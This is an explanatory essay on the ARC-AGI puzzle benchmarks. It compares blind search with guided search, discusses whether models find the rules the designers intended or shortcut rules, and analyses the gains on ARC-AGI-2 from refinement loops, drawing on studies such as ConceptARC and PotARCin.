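Better hardware hardly helps, since a computer a hundred times faster can add only one operation to the chain in the same time. Guiding the search helps much more. If something looks at the examples and narrows the choice to five plausible operations at each step, there are only $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, chains of ten operations, and the computer can test them all in ten seconds. But the guidance has to be good, because if the five include the right operation only 90% of the time, they will include it at all ten steps in only 35% of cases.

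*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents the early ARC solvers as examples of search making up for weak learned knowledge. The table shows how quickly such a search becomes impractical.

### How these solvers have scored

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name Icecuber, won the first ARC competition in 2020 with an enumerator. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), the program had 42 functions in 142 variants and tried chains of up to four. There are about 407 million possible chains of four, which the imaginary computer above would test in under seven minutes. The program then combined the resulting grids to build some answers that no single chain could produce. It scored 20.6% on the secret tasks. *MADIL* (2025) reports that solvers of this type usually stop at chains of three or four, and that most have scored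 under 10%.

The best result for a single brute-force entry on the secret ARC-AGI-1 tasks is 40%, from Agnis Liukis. Chollet and colleagues also pooled the 2020 entries, nearly all of them brute-force programs, and found that together they had solved 49% of the tasks. Pfister and Jud are therefore clearly right that trying combinations can solve a good part of the original benchmark, though none of those entries solved the remaining 51%. Chollet and colleagues tried to exclude tasks that brute force could solve when they designed ARC-AGI-2. Wind's program scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of the first benchmark and 1.6% on the second.

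Case and Danger's 2026 paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot compresses a task's grids by searching for short programs that account for them accurately. The search is evolutionary, and hand-written pattern-matchers that encode core knowledge steer it towards promising programs. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035.

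Case and Danger consider this comparable to the top three competition scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because the competition used secret tasks, while AlexNot's score comes from public ones that anyone can study. But AlexNot also helped in the competition itself, where an ensemble of it and the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53%. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show "non-trivial fluid intelligence". A sceptic could reply that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the pattern-matchers. Either way, 30 seconds of guided search did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than Wind's enumeration, so AlexNot's score is poor evidence of what trying combinations blindly can do.

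### Is there a small, fixed set of operations?

In one sense, a limited set of operations must be enough for ARC, because some combination of the basic instructions in any general-purpose programming language will express every ARC rule. But this is true of every problem a computer can solve, so it doesn't make ARC special. Trying combinations works only if the operations suit the puzzles so well that short chains are enough.

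Choosing such operations is difficult. Simon Ouellette wrote six operations for finding the objects in a grid, each based on a different notion of what an object is (*Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, 2024). The operations still failed in many cases, and he planned to replace them with a neural network. Pfister and Jud note that Chollet's list of core knowledge leaves out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which several tasks require. They add that it isn't clear where the list ends, since it includes addition, from which one can derive multiplication, then division, and then prime numbers.

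In an interview quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), Chollet said that crude brute force can solve ARC at human level if it has the right DSL. That is a lot to assume. Whoever designs the DSL decides what counts as an object and which changes are worth naming, and Pfister and Jud consider this work of representation the harder part. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) makes a similar point using Chollet's own measure of intelligence. Each operation a developer adds gives the system more prior knowledge, so by that measure it counts as less intelligent for the same score.

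This is a fair criticism of hand-built solvers, but it is hard to extend to o3. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody gave the model a list of grid operations. It received rows of numbers and had to work out whether a puzzle was about objects, symmetry or counting. However, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The model may have learned from those tasks what kinds of rule to expect, but learning a representation from examples is different from being given one by a programmer.

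### Did o3 succeed by massive trialling?

On this point, Pfister and Jud rely on a December 2024 post in which Chollet described a search through an enormous number of paths. Chollet was speculating about the search, and he wrote in the same post that the results were not just brute force.

If he was right that o3's candidate programs were plans in English, the model also lacked the exact, automatic check that makes testing huge numbers of programs effective on ARC. It could still apply a rule to an example in its written working and compare the result, but the same fallible network would do the checking.

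The number of candidates is also evidence against brute force. Shortly before o3's result, Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's program-writing method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. The o3 preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples per task.

A sample's length limits how many candidate rules it can contain. If o3 could state and check a rule in 100 tokens, which is a generous assumption, a sample of 56,000 tokens would hold 560 rules. The six samples in o3's smaller run would then hold 3,360, and 1,024 samples would hold about 573,000. A DSL with 100 operations has 10,000 chains of just two operations. In the smaller run, o3 therefore solved three-quarters of the puzzles while considering fewer candidates than a blind enumerator needs to check to cover every two-step program. Its network must have ruled out nearly all possible rules before writing any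 down.

Other successful systems also use few explicit candidates. Jeremy Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a program that prompts the model Grok-4 for 30 candidate rules in plain English. If none is perfect, it revises the five best separately and then writes five more that draw on the best so far, for at most 40 attempts. Grok-4 is itself a reasoning model, so each attempt may involve further trial and error that isn't visible. *MADIL* likens language models' mass generation of programs to brute force, which seems fair for Greenblatt's thousands of programs per puzzle but less so for Berman's 40 attempts.

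*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that is closer to Pfister and Jud's description. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. Its trialling is still not massive, because it had only twelve hours on four modest processors. Case and Danger report that the competition has 240 tasks, so the system had about three minutes per task. In that time, the enumerator in the table would finish the chains of four operations and less than 1% of the chains of five.

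Pfister and Jud have a stronger case when they call o3 inefficient, because their definition of intelligence includes efficiency and the larger run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. But the extra thousand samples raised the score by only about 12 points, so most of the score must have come from something else.

### Can anyone check real solutions in advance?

Pfister and Jud give the example of a coffee machine. Pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink, so nobody can try every combination, and a mistake in driving a car can be far worse. A robot can rehearse its movements in a simulation, but only if someone already knows the relevant conditions well enough to build the simulation. The rehearsed movement is therefore a skill by their definition.

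The comparison confuses submitting an answer with checking an idea against known examples. Pressing the buttons corresponds to submitting an output grid, and ARC allows only two attempts at that. Checking an idea against examples the solver has already seen doesn't use up an attempt. Similarly, someone who has watched three colleagues make coffee can test a theory about the buttons against what they remember, without touching the machine. Scientists do the same when they compare a theory with existing data. Case and Danger call ARC "science in miniature", and they adapted AlexNot to recover known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. ARC does leave out the work of deciding what to observe, and it doesn't penalize each observation, so games that penalize every trial are a different test.

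This premise also supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the scarcity of free attempts in the real world is a problem for a system only to the extent that it relies on them. A system that needs 100 million attempts per puzzle will be helpless where it gets only one, but one that usually finds the rule within a few attempts may cope quite well there, even if its developers let it make a thousand attempts on the benchmark.

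### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in 1976 that all problem-solving is search. On their account, to have a problem is to have a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, but no way to go straight to a candidate that passes. For example, a person could solve 7x + 2 = 3x + 10 by trying numbers until one works, or by subtracting 3x from both sides, then subtracting 2, then dividing by 4. Each step of the algebra removes a difference between the equation and the form "x = something". Newell and Simon counted the algebra as search too, but with no wrong turns, because knowledge of equations guides every step.

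They called this guided search "heuristic search". They thought a system shows intelligence by using its knowledge and information it gains about the problem to produce good candidates early. Searching a lot is, in their view, a sign that the system has too little knowledge. They reported that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred continuations of a position, while the chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million. By this standard, o3 can search and still count as intelligent, depending on how selective its search is.

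Newell and Simon also discussed the cut chessboard puzzle, and suggested that a solver who finds the colour argument may still be searching, but through ways of representing the problem rather than arrangements of dominoes. If so, Pfister and Jud's exploration is also a search, and calling a process "search" does not by itself tell us whether it is mechanical or intelligent problem-solving. Newell and Simon admitted that researchers knew very little about how a machine could search for representations.

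In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. The number of such conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle record every one in which one party's replies all make sense. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the reply that comes next. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

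No one could build this machine. Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ recorded conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If behaviour of this quality could exist without intelligence, intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

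Block also addressed Newell and Simon's view that an intelligent system has to keep the number of candidates it searches from exploding exponentially. Someone might therefore define intelligence as giving sensible answers without such an explosion, which would exclude the machine with its impossible list. Block replied that this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a trimmed version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may only postpone it too.

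### Where guided search falls

Block asked whether a system thinks or reasons at all, while Newell and Simon, like Pfister and Jud, treat intelligence as a matter of degree. A wasteful solver could therefore do badly by Newell and Simon's standard and still pass Block's.

Unlike Block's machine, a blind enumerator stores no answers and can produce a grid that nobody has thought of. But what mattered most to Block was how the machine processes information. He held that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and that it would be no smarter if its recordings had come about by cosmic accident. Running through every chain in order is nearly as elementary. Block did allow for intelligent machines, and wrote that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own.

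Whether a guided search counts as intelligence depends on how the guide chooses what to try. If the guide matches each puzzle to a near-copy from training, the system resembles Block's machine with a little search added. A system whose guide infers from the examples which ideas are worth trying is intelligent in Newell and Simon's sense.

We can't tell which of these a model is doing from how much it searches. Suppose a guide reduces $10^{20}$ possible rules to a thousand. Picking one rule out of $10^{20}$ takes about 66 bits of information, and picking one out of a thousand takes about 10, so the guide has supplied about 56 bits. Some of these bits may come from reading the examples closely, such as noticing that every output is a cropped part of its input. Others may come from knowing what sort of rule puzzle-makers like. In Chollet's formula, only the knowledge the system brought with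 it counts as priors and lowers its intelligence. Pfister and Jud's definition counts both heavy search and heavy knowledge against a system, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so we can't use it to decide whether a system that knows more and searches less is more intelligent.

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes human solvers as testing hypotheses one at a time and consciously considering only a few, because deliberate thought is slow and limited. A person or model that solves a puzzle on the second try may have understood something new or may have seen a similar puzzle before. To tell the difference, a tester has to change the puzzles until stored knowledge stops helping, and then see whether the solver still needs only a few attempts.

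## Do models find the rule people intended, or another rule that fits?

A solver that needs only a few attempts may still have used a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend, and you can't tell from a correct grid. This matters because people often take a high score as a sign that a model reasons with core knowledge, such as the notion of an object. Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Someone can perform better than their competence if a shortcut happens to work, or worse if, for example, they have bad eyesight.

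### One grid, two rules

Here is another invented task, with 0 as the background:

```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

0 5 5         7 0 0         0 0 0         0 8 0
2 2 0         7 0 0         0 0 4         0 0 0
0 0 0         0 3 3         1 1 1         6 6 0

becomes       becomes       becomes       becomes

0 5 5         7 0 0         0 0 0         ? ? ?
0 0 0         7 0 0         0 0 4         ? ? ?
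0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0         ? ? ?
```

Most people would say the rule is to keep the upper shape and erase the lower one. A solver could also keep the cells with the highest number and erase everything else. Both rules fit all three examples and keep the 8 in the test, so a solver using either one would get full marks. If the test had a 6 on top and 8s below, only the first rule would give the right answer.

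The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so someone looking at a picture of the grids would never think of the second rule, which works here by coincidence. If a designer picks two colours at random for each grid, the upper shape has the higher number half the time, so this shortcut fits all three examples in one puzzle out of eight. With only two examples, it fits in one out of four. A model that can try many such shortcuts has a fair chance of finding one that fits.

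### The ConceptARC study

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Melanie Mitchell, asked models to state their rules and checked those rules by hand. They first posted the paper in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* The figures here come from their October 2026 revision, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

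They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", and three test grids per task, for 480 tests in total. The main models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted the puzzles as rows of numbers and as images, with and without permission to run Python code. The team ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort, and gave Claude and Gemini 16,000 reasoning tokens to approximate the medium setting. Every prompt asked for both the output grid and the rule in words, and each model had one attempt per test.

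The team sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the examples without capturing that idea, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. One person labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreement. For comparison, they also labelled rules that people had written for the original ConceptARC study. Those participants saw the puzzles as images and got 73% of the test grids right on their first try.

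The table shows the results at medium effort with Python. The three middle columns break down the correct grids, and the remainder are correct grids with unclear or missing rules. The last column counts intended rules across all 480 tests, including those where the grid was wrong. For text, it is calculated from the published shares.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Intended rule, all tests |
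|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | unknown |

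When the grids were presented as text, o3 slightly outscored people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. When they were presented as images, o3's accuracy fell sharply, but it stated the intended rule much more often than it produced the right grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' abstract reasoning in text and understates it in images.

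The second half of that conclusion holds for all three models, but the first half holds less consistently. Across all tests, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than the rate at which it stated the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the correct grid, because it often understood the puzzle but made a mistake in applying the rule.

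Some of the unintended rules are much like the invented shortcut above. In one "above and below" task, o3 looked for the "largest non-zero colour" and overwrote the cells above it. The intended rule was about the colour that was out of place, which happened to have the higher number in both examples. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by its density, meaning the share of its bounding box that it filled. This worked for every test grid in the task, but would fail if the bottom shape were denser. Another task had only two plausible outputs, a line along the top or down the right-hand side, so an unintended rule would still be right about half the time.

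People's descriptions of their rules were much more likely to mention objects, shapes or lines, while the models' descriptions more often mentioned cells, rows, columns and values. Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the two word lists themselves.

The study also gives some evidence on whether extra test-time compute helps a model find the intended rule or just any rule that fits. On tasks presented as text, without Python, raising o3's effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 68% to 77%. Multiplying out the published shares shows that intended rules rose only from 54% to 55% of tests, while unintended rules rose from 21% to 28% and wrong rules fell from 25% to 17%. This looks like a model searching until it finds any rule that fits. With Python, though, the same increase in effort raised intended rules from 48% to 57% and left unintended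 rules almost unchanged. The labels covered only one run of each setting, so neither pattern is well established.

### Can a stated rule be trusted?

A model may solve a puzzle with one rule and state another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had produced, and it did in over 90% of cases for every model they checked, in both text and images. The models therefore weren't routinely making up rules unrelated to their answers. In the most important cases, though, the intended rule and a shortcut lead to the same grid, so the check can't show which one the model followed.

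Comparing grid accuracy for each kind of rule gives better evidence. In the table's text setting, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The stated rule therefore helps predict whether the grid is right, although harder puzzles may cause both the unintended rules and the wrong grids.

A separate test does not rely on stated rules. The team replaced the digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. This leaves each puzzle unchanged but removes any shortcut based on the size of a number. They gave both versions of the public evaluation tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at medium effort and with two runs of each.

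| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks, which accustomed the model to the usual digits and perhaps to numerical shortcuts. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to read, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score in a notation chosen to be unfamiliar.

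Labelling rules also takes judgement. Four members of the team independently labelled 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% on average, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the published shortcuts is a borderline case. In an "inside and outside" task, Gemini erased coloured cells that touched a stretch of background connected to the edge of the grid. The team counted this as a substitute for the idea of containment, but being connected to the edge is close to how a programmer would define "outside". The rule would go wrong mainly on thick shapes, where some cells don't touch the background.

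When Stephen Downes, who writes about learning, discussed the study on his website, he raised the more basic objection that solvers have to work out what the puzzles' author intended. A different rule can fit every example without any mistake in logic, but the designers' rule decides which test grid counts as correct. Still, the intended rules are not arbitrary, since 91% of the people who got the grid right and wrote a rule clear enough to classify gave the intended one.

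The human comparison also has gaps. The original study collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and about 19% of the rules attached to correct grids were unclear or missing. If all of those rules were shortcuts, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the missing data. People also worked from pictures, in which colours have no numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would use the same numerical shortcuts.

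### Tests on models from 2026

All three main models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not repeat the hand-labelling on later ones. Two related studies from late 2026 examine whether newer models can use a rule reliably once they seem to have found it.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, mostly at low reasoning effort. For each puzzle, a model had to produce the usual test grid and use the rule in five other ways. It had to write the rule as a Python program, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The puzzles were the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new tasks the team wrote. In each table cell, the first figure is for the public tasks and the second is for the new ones.

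| Model | Test grid | Program | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% / 31% | 74% / 14% | 47% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 45% | 79% / 12% | 58% / 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% / 64% | 67% / 25% | 38% / 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% / 17% | 65% / 10% | 39% / 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% / 24% | 57% / 6% | 21% / 1% |

Testing the models' programs is the most direct check for shortcuts. The team ran each program on many further examples of the same rule, where one that relied on a coincidence, such as a convenient colour number, would eventually fail. On the public tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote a working program about ten percentage points less often than they produced the right grid, and Claude 21 points less often. Shortcuts could account for roughly that share of the correct grids at most, because some programs fail from a bug even when the idea is right. On the new tasks, the gaps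 were much wider for the three commercial models. Those tasks were probably harder, and the models had probably seen many of the public ones in training, so the difference between the two sets has more than one cause.

The column for all five uses understates how well the models did at each use. A solver that succeeded 85% of the time at each use would pass all five only 44% of the time if its successes were independent. When GPT-5.4 had written a correct program, it misjudged only 90 of 3,185 new pairs, or about 3%, though it failed to invent a valid pair about 18% of the time. These error rates are more informative than another figure the team reports, that when a model had written a correct program but got another part wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the public tasks. Low agreement is expected in those cases because a wrong answer will nearly always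 disagree with a correct program.

No one has measured how well people do on the five uses. The team checked only that at least one colleague could produce the test grid for each new task. Many people who can solve a grid puzzle can't write Python.

*PotARCin* also shows that results depend heavily on who defines the rule. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, the position of a grey cell in a three-cell row determines the row's colour. An existing program that generates extra examples extends this rule to wider rows by dividing them into three regions. That reading fits the original examples, but a solver has little reason to think of it. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the team tested them on examples from that generator's broader versions of the tasks.

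Extra reasoning helped Claude state the rule and apply it elsewhere, as well as produce the grid. Without a thinking budget, Claude's success with programs on the public tasks fell from 67% to 48%, and its success at all five uses fell from 38% to 22%. This suggests that test-time compute does more than help a model find an answer that fits.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three. They tested only open models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Partial rules and shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that always found the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would solve all ten grids on only about 60% of puzzles.

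Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles Qwen3.5-27B represented internally as similar. Puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar representations than puzzles that didn't in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. For shared concepts such as "inside and outside", the figure was 65%. The network seems to have formed abstractions that carry over between quite different puzzles, though they match the designers' concepts only loosely. The researchers have not shown that the model relies on these representations to produce its answers.

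### Did early models fail to reason, or fail to see?

Accuracy may have understated the competence of early language models, which scored near zero on text versions of the tasks, just as it can with images. Mikel Bober-Irizar, who writes as anokas, argued this in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, just after OpenAI announced o3. He sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 coped up to around 4,096. People's success rates did not depend on grid size.

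A language model reads a grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar and a colleague let models such as GPT-4 try each puzzle both by rows and by columns, which raised their scores by up to 100%. To test the effect of size directly, Bober-Irizar took 39 tasks that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and duplicated every row and column. The rule stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

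Chance explains only part of that drop. When Bober-Irizar retested o1-mini on 57 tasks it had solved for ARC Prize, it solved 39 of them (68%) again at their original size, but only 21% of the enlarged tasks. Perception may not be solely responsible, because a larger grid also requires a longer answer, with more chances to drop a row. Bober-Irizar noticed that o3 sometimes had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size.

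He concluded that ARC-AGI had understated how well the earlier models could reason and may have overstated o3's advance. Many of the tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle grids of that size will gain many points at once, even if its reasoning has improved only a little.

Studies of models that read images support the same conclusion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each picture in words, one at a time, before it tried to find the rule. On a simplified version of ARC, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%, so it still failed four-fifths of the puzzles. The researchers also read through the models' failures on three sets of puzzles and attributed about 80% to misperception. They credit the whole improvement to better perception, but the descriptions also gave the model more working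 to draw on, and the researchers had instructed it to look for the kinds of features people notice.

Newer models have had trouble with pictures of grids too. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus had an F1 score of only 30% when locating the filled squares in a 15-by-15 grid. F1 combines precision (the share of reported squares that were filled) and recall (the share of filled squares that were reported). *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that presenting ARC grids as images instead of text lowered scores. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues saw signs of misperception in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's.

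Pictures may sometimes improve performance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) applies the perception explanation to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves without finishing when it read the screen as numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 moves when given a picture. Banwait ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

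The models may also have taken shortcuts partly because they had difficulty seeing objects. They tended to give rules about cells, rows and colour values, which are easier to state when the grid arrives as digits. The ConceptARC results for images don't test this idea cleanly. With images, o3 used unintended rules for about as many of its correct grids as it did with text, but it had Python in both settings and could have used it to turn the images back into numbers.

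## What explains the gains on puzzles built to resist search?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a second set of grid puzzles, in March 2025. It wanted puzzles that people could still solve but that a program couldn't solve by trying combinations of operations. The best AI systems that spring solved about 3% of them. By the end of 2026, the leading commercial model solved over 95%, and the winner of ARC Prize's yearly competition solved 91% on a small computing budget.

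The gains could come from better search, training on similar puzzles, or better general reasoning. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how much compute success should take and which systems should achieve it.

### The design of ARC-AGI-2

Most puzzles in the first set involve a single change, such as objects falling to the bottom of the grid. Chollet and colleagues designed the new ones to combine several. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on that of the previous one. In some tasks, the way a rule applies depends on a feature of the grid, and others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the grid.

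Each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs, which makes blind search much harder. The designers also compared the tasks and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two of them. These defences work against blind search, but not against a system that can tell from the examples that the first step is a crop.

The designers also changed how they handled the secret tasks. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants can learn a little about the tasks from each score by changing a program and seeing whether its score goes up. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for scoring during a competition and another 120 private tasks for the final ranking. The competition's "public leaderboard" therefore shows scores on the semi-private tasks, which entrants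 never see, rather than on the published ones.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 407 people on candidate tasks between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants had a short tutorial on the software and no practice beforehand. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and succeeded in 62% of them, typically taking a little over two minutes.

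ARC Prize included a task in the final evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it, so people solve 100% of the benchmark only in the sense that every task was solved by someone. This rule allows some quite hard tasks. If only 30% of people can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is an 85% chance that two or more will succeed. The success rate on the included tasks is a better guide to what one person can do. It was 75% of attempts counted by task and 66% counted by test grid.

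Participants' occupations, programming skill, mathematical background and self-reported aptitude for puzzles had no clear relationship to how well they did. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised skill.

### From 3% to above 90%

The table shows scores from spring 2025 to the end of 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's competition, gives the competition result and the first result from Poetiq, a start-up that builds software around other companies' models. Poetiq's second result comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives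 the result of the latest competition.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium effort | Semi-private | 3.0% | — |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
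| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with GPT-5.2 | Public | 75% | under $8 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 95.8% | — |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | Private | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

The last cost is an upper limit, based on the $50 compute budget that ARC Prize allows competition entries for 120 tasks. Fields Model is Yi-Chia Chen's team name. Three other teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize had set for its top prizes. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the winning score came from hidden tasks.

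Poetiq's 75% is weaker evidence than the other scores because it comes from the public tasks, which anyone can study and many models have probably seen in training. The three evaluation sets are otherwise about equally hard. ARC Prize matched them so that people's average accuracy differs by at most one percentage point.

The low scores of May 2025 fit the sceptics' view that reasoning models depended on search much as Wind's blind enumerator did, but they don't establish it. Between the first benchmark and the second, o3 fell from 53% to 3%, and the system built by the ARChitects, the winning team of 2024, fell from 56% to 2.5%. The enumerator lost a similar proportion of its score, while people did about as well on the new tasks as online workers had on the old ones. However, Chollet and colleagues regard scores under 5% as mostly noise, and 3% of 120 tasks is fewer than four, so scores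 this low can show that the systems failed but not that they failed for the same reason.

### What a refinement loop adds

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. A refinement loop repeatedly turns one candidate solution into a slightly better one, using feedback on what went wrong. Poetiq's software does this with programs. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape and erase the rest. A loop of this kind would go roughly as follows:

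1. The language model reads the examples and writes a program. Its first attempt keeps whichever shape touches the bottom edge.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on all the examples. It reproduces the first two, but in the third it keeps a small shape at the bottom and erases a larger one above it.
3. The loop gives the model its program back, together with the wrong grid and the right one.
4. The model notices that the shape that should have survived is the larger one, and rewrites the program.
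5. The new program reproduces every example, so the software runs it on the test grid.
6. The system carries out several such runs and combines their answers.

A reasoning model on its own can also propose a rule, test it and revise it. But it has to apply the rule in its written reasoning, where it can miscount cells or lose track of a row. The loop adds an exact test and keeps the model from stopping at a rule that doesn't fit the examples. It can't catch a wrong rule that fits every example. Combining several runs gives some protection against this, provided the runs don't all make the same mistake.

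The loop increased Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, so it solved a third of the puzzles the model had failed. It also made each task 38 times as expensive, at $31. The model alone cost about $2.60 for every puzzle it solved, while each additional puzzle the loop solved cost about $131. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. Comparing the loop with the model alone doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because nobody spent the same $31 per task on independent attempts and a vote among their answers.

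The gain is still much larger than the 12 points o3 gained on the first benchmark by going from 6 to 1,024 samples. So search explains part of what happened in late 2025, if search includes revising a program after seeing its errors. This kind of revision resembles Newell and Simon's heuristic search more than enumeration, because the model can use each failure to choose what to try next. ARC Prize (2025) goes further in its analysis of that year's results and says that, from the viewpoint of information theory, "refinement is intelligence".

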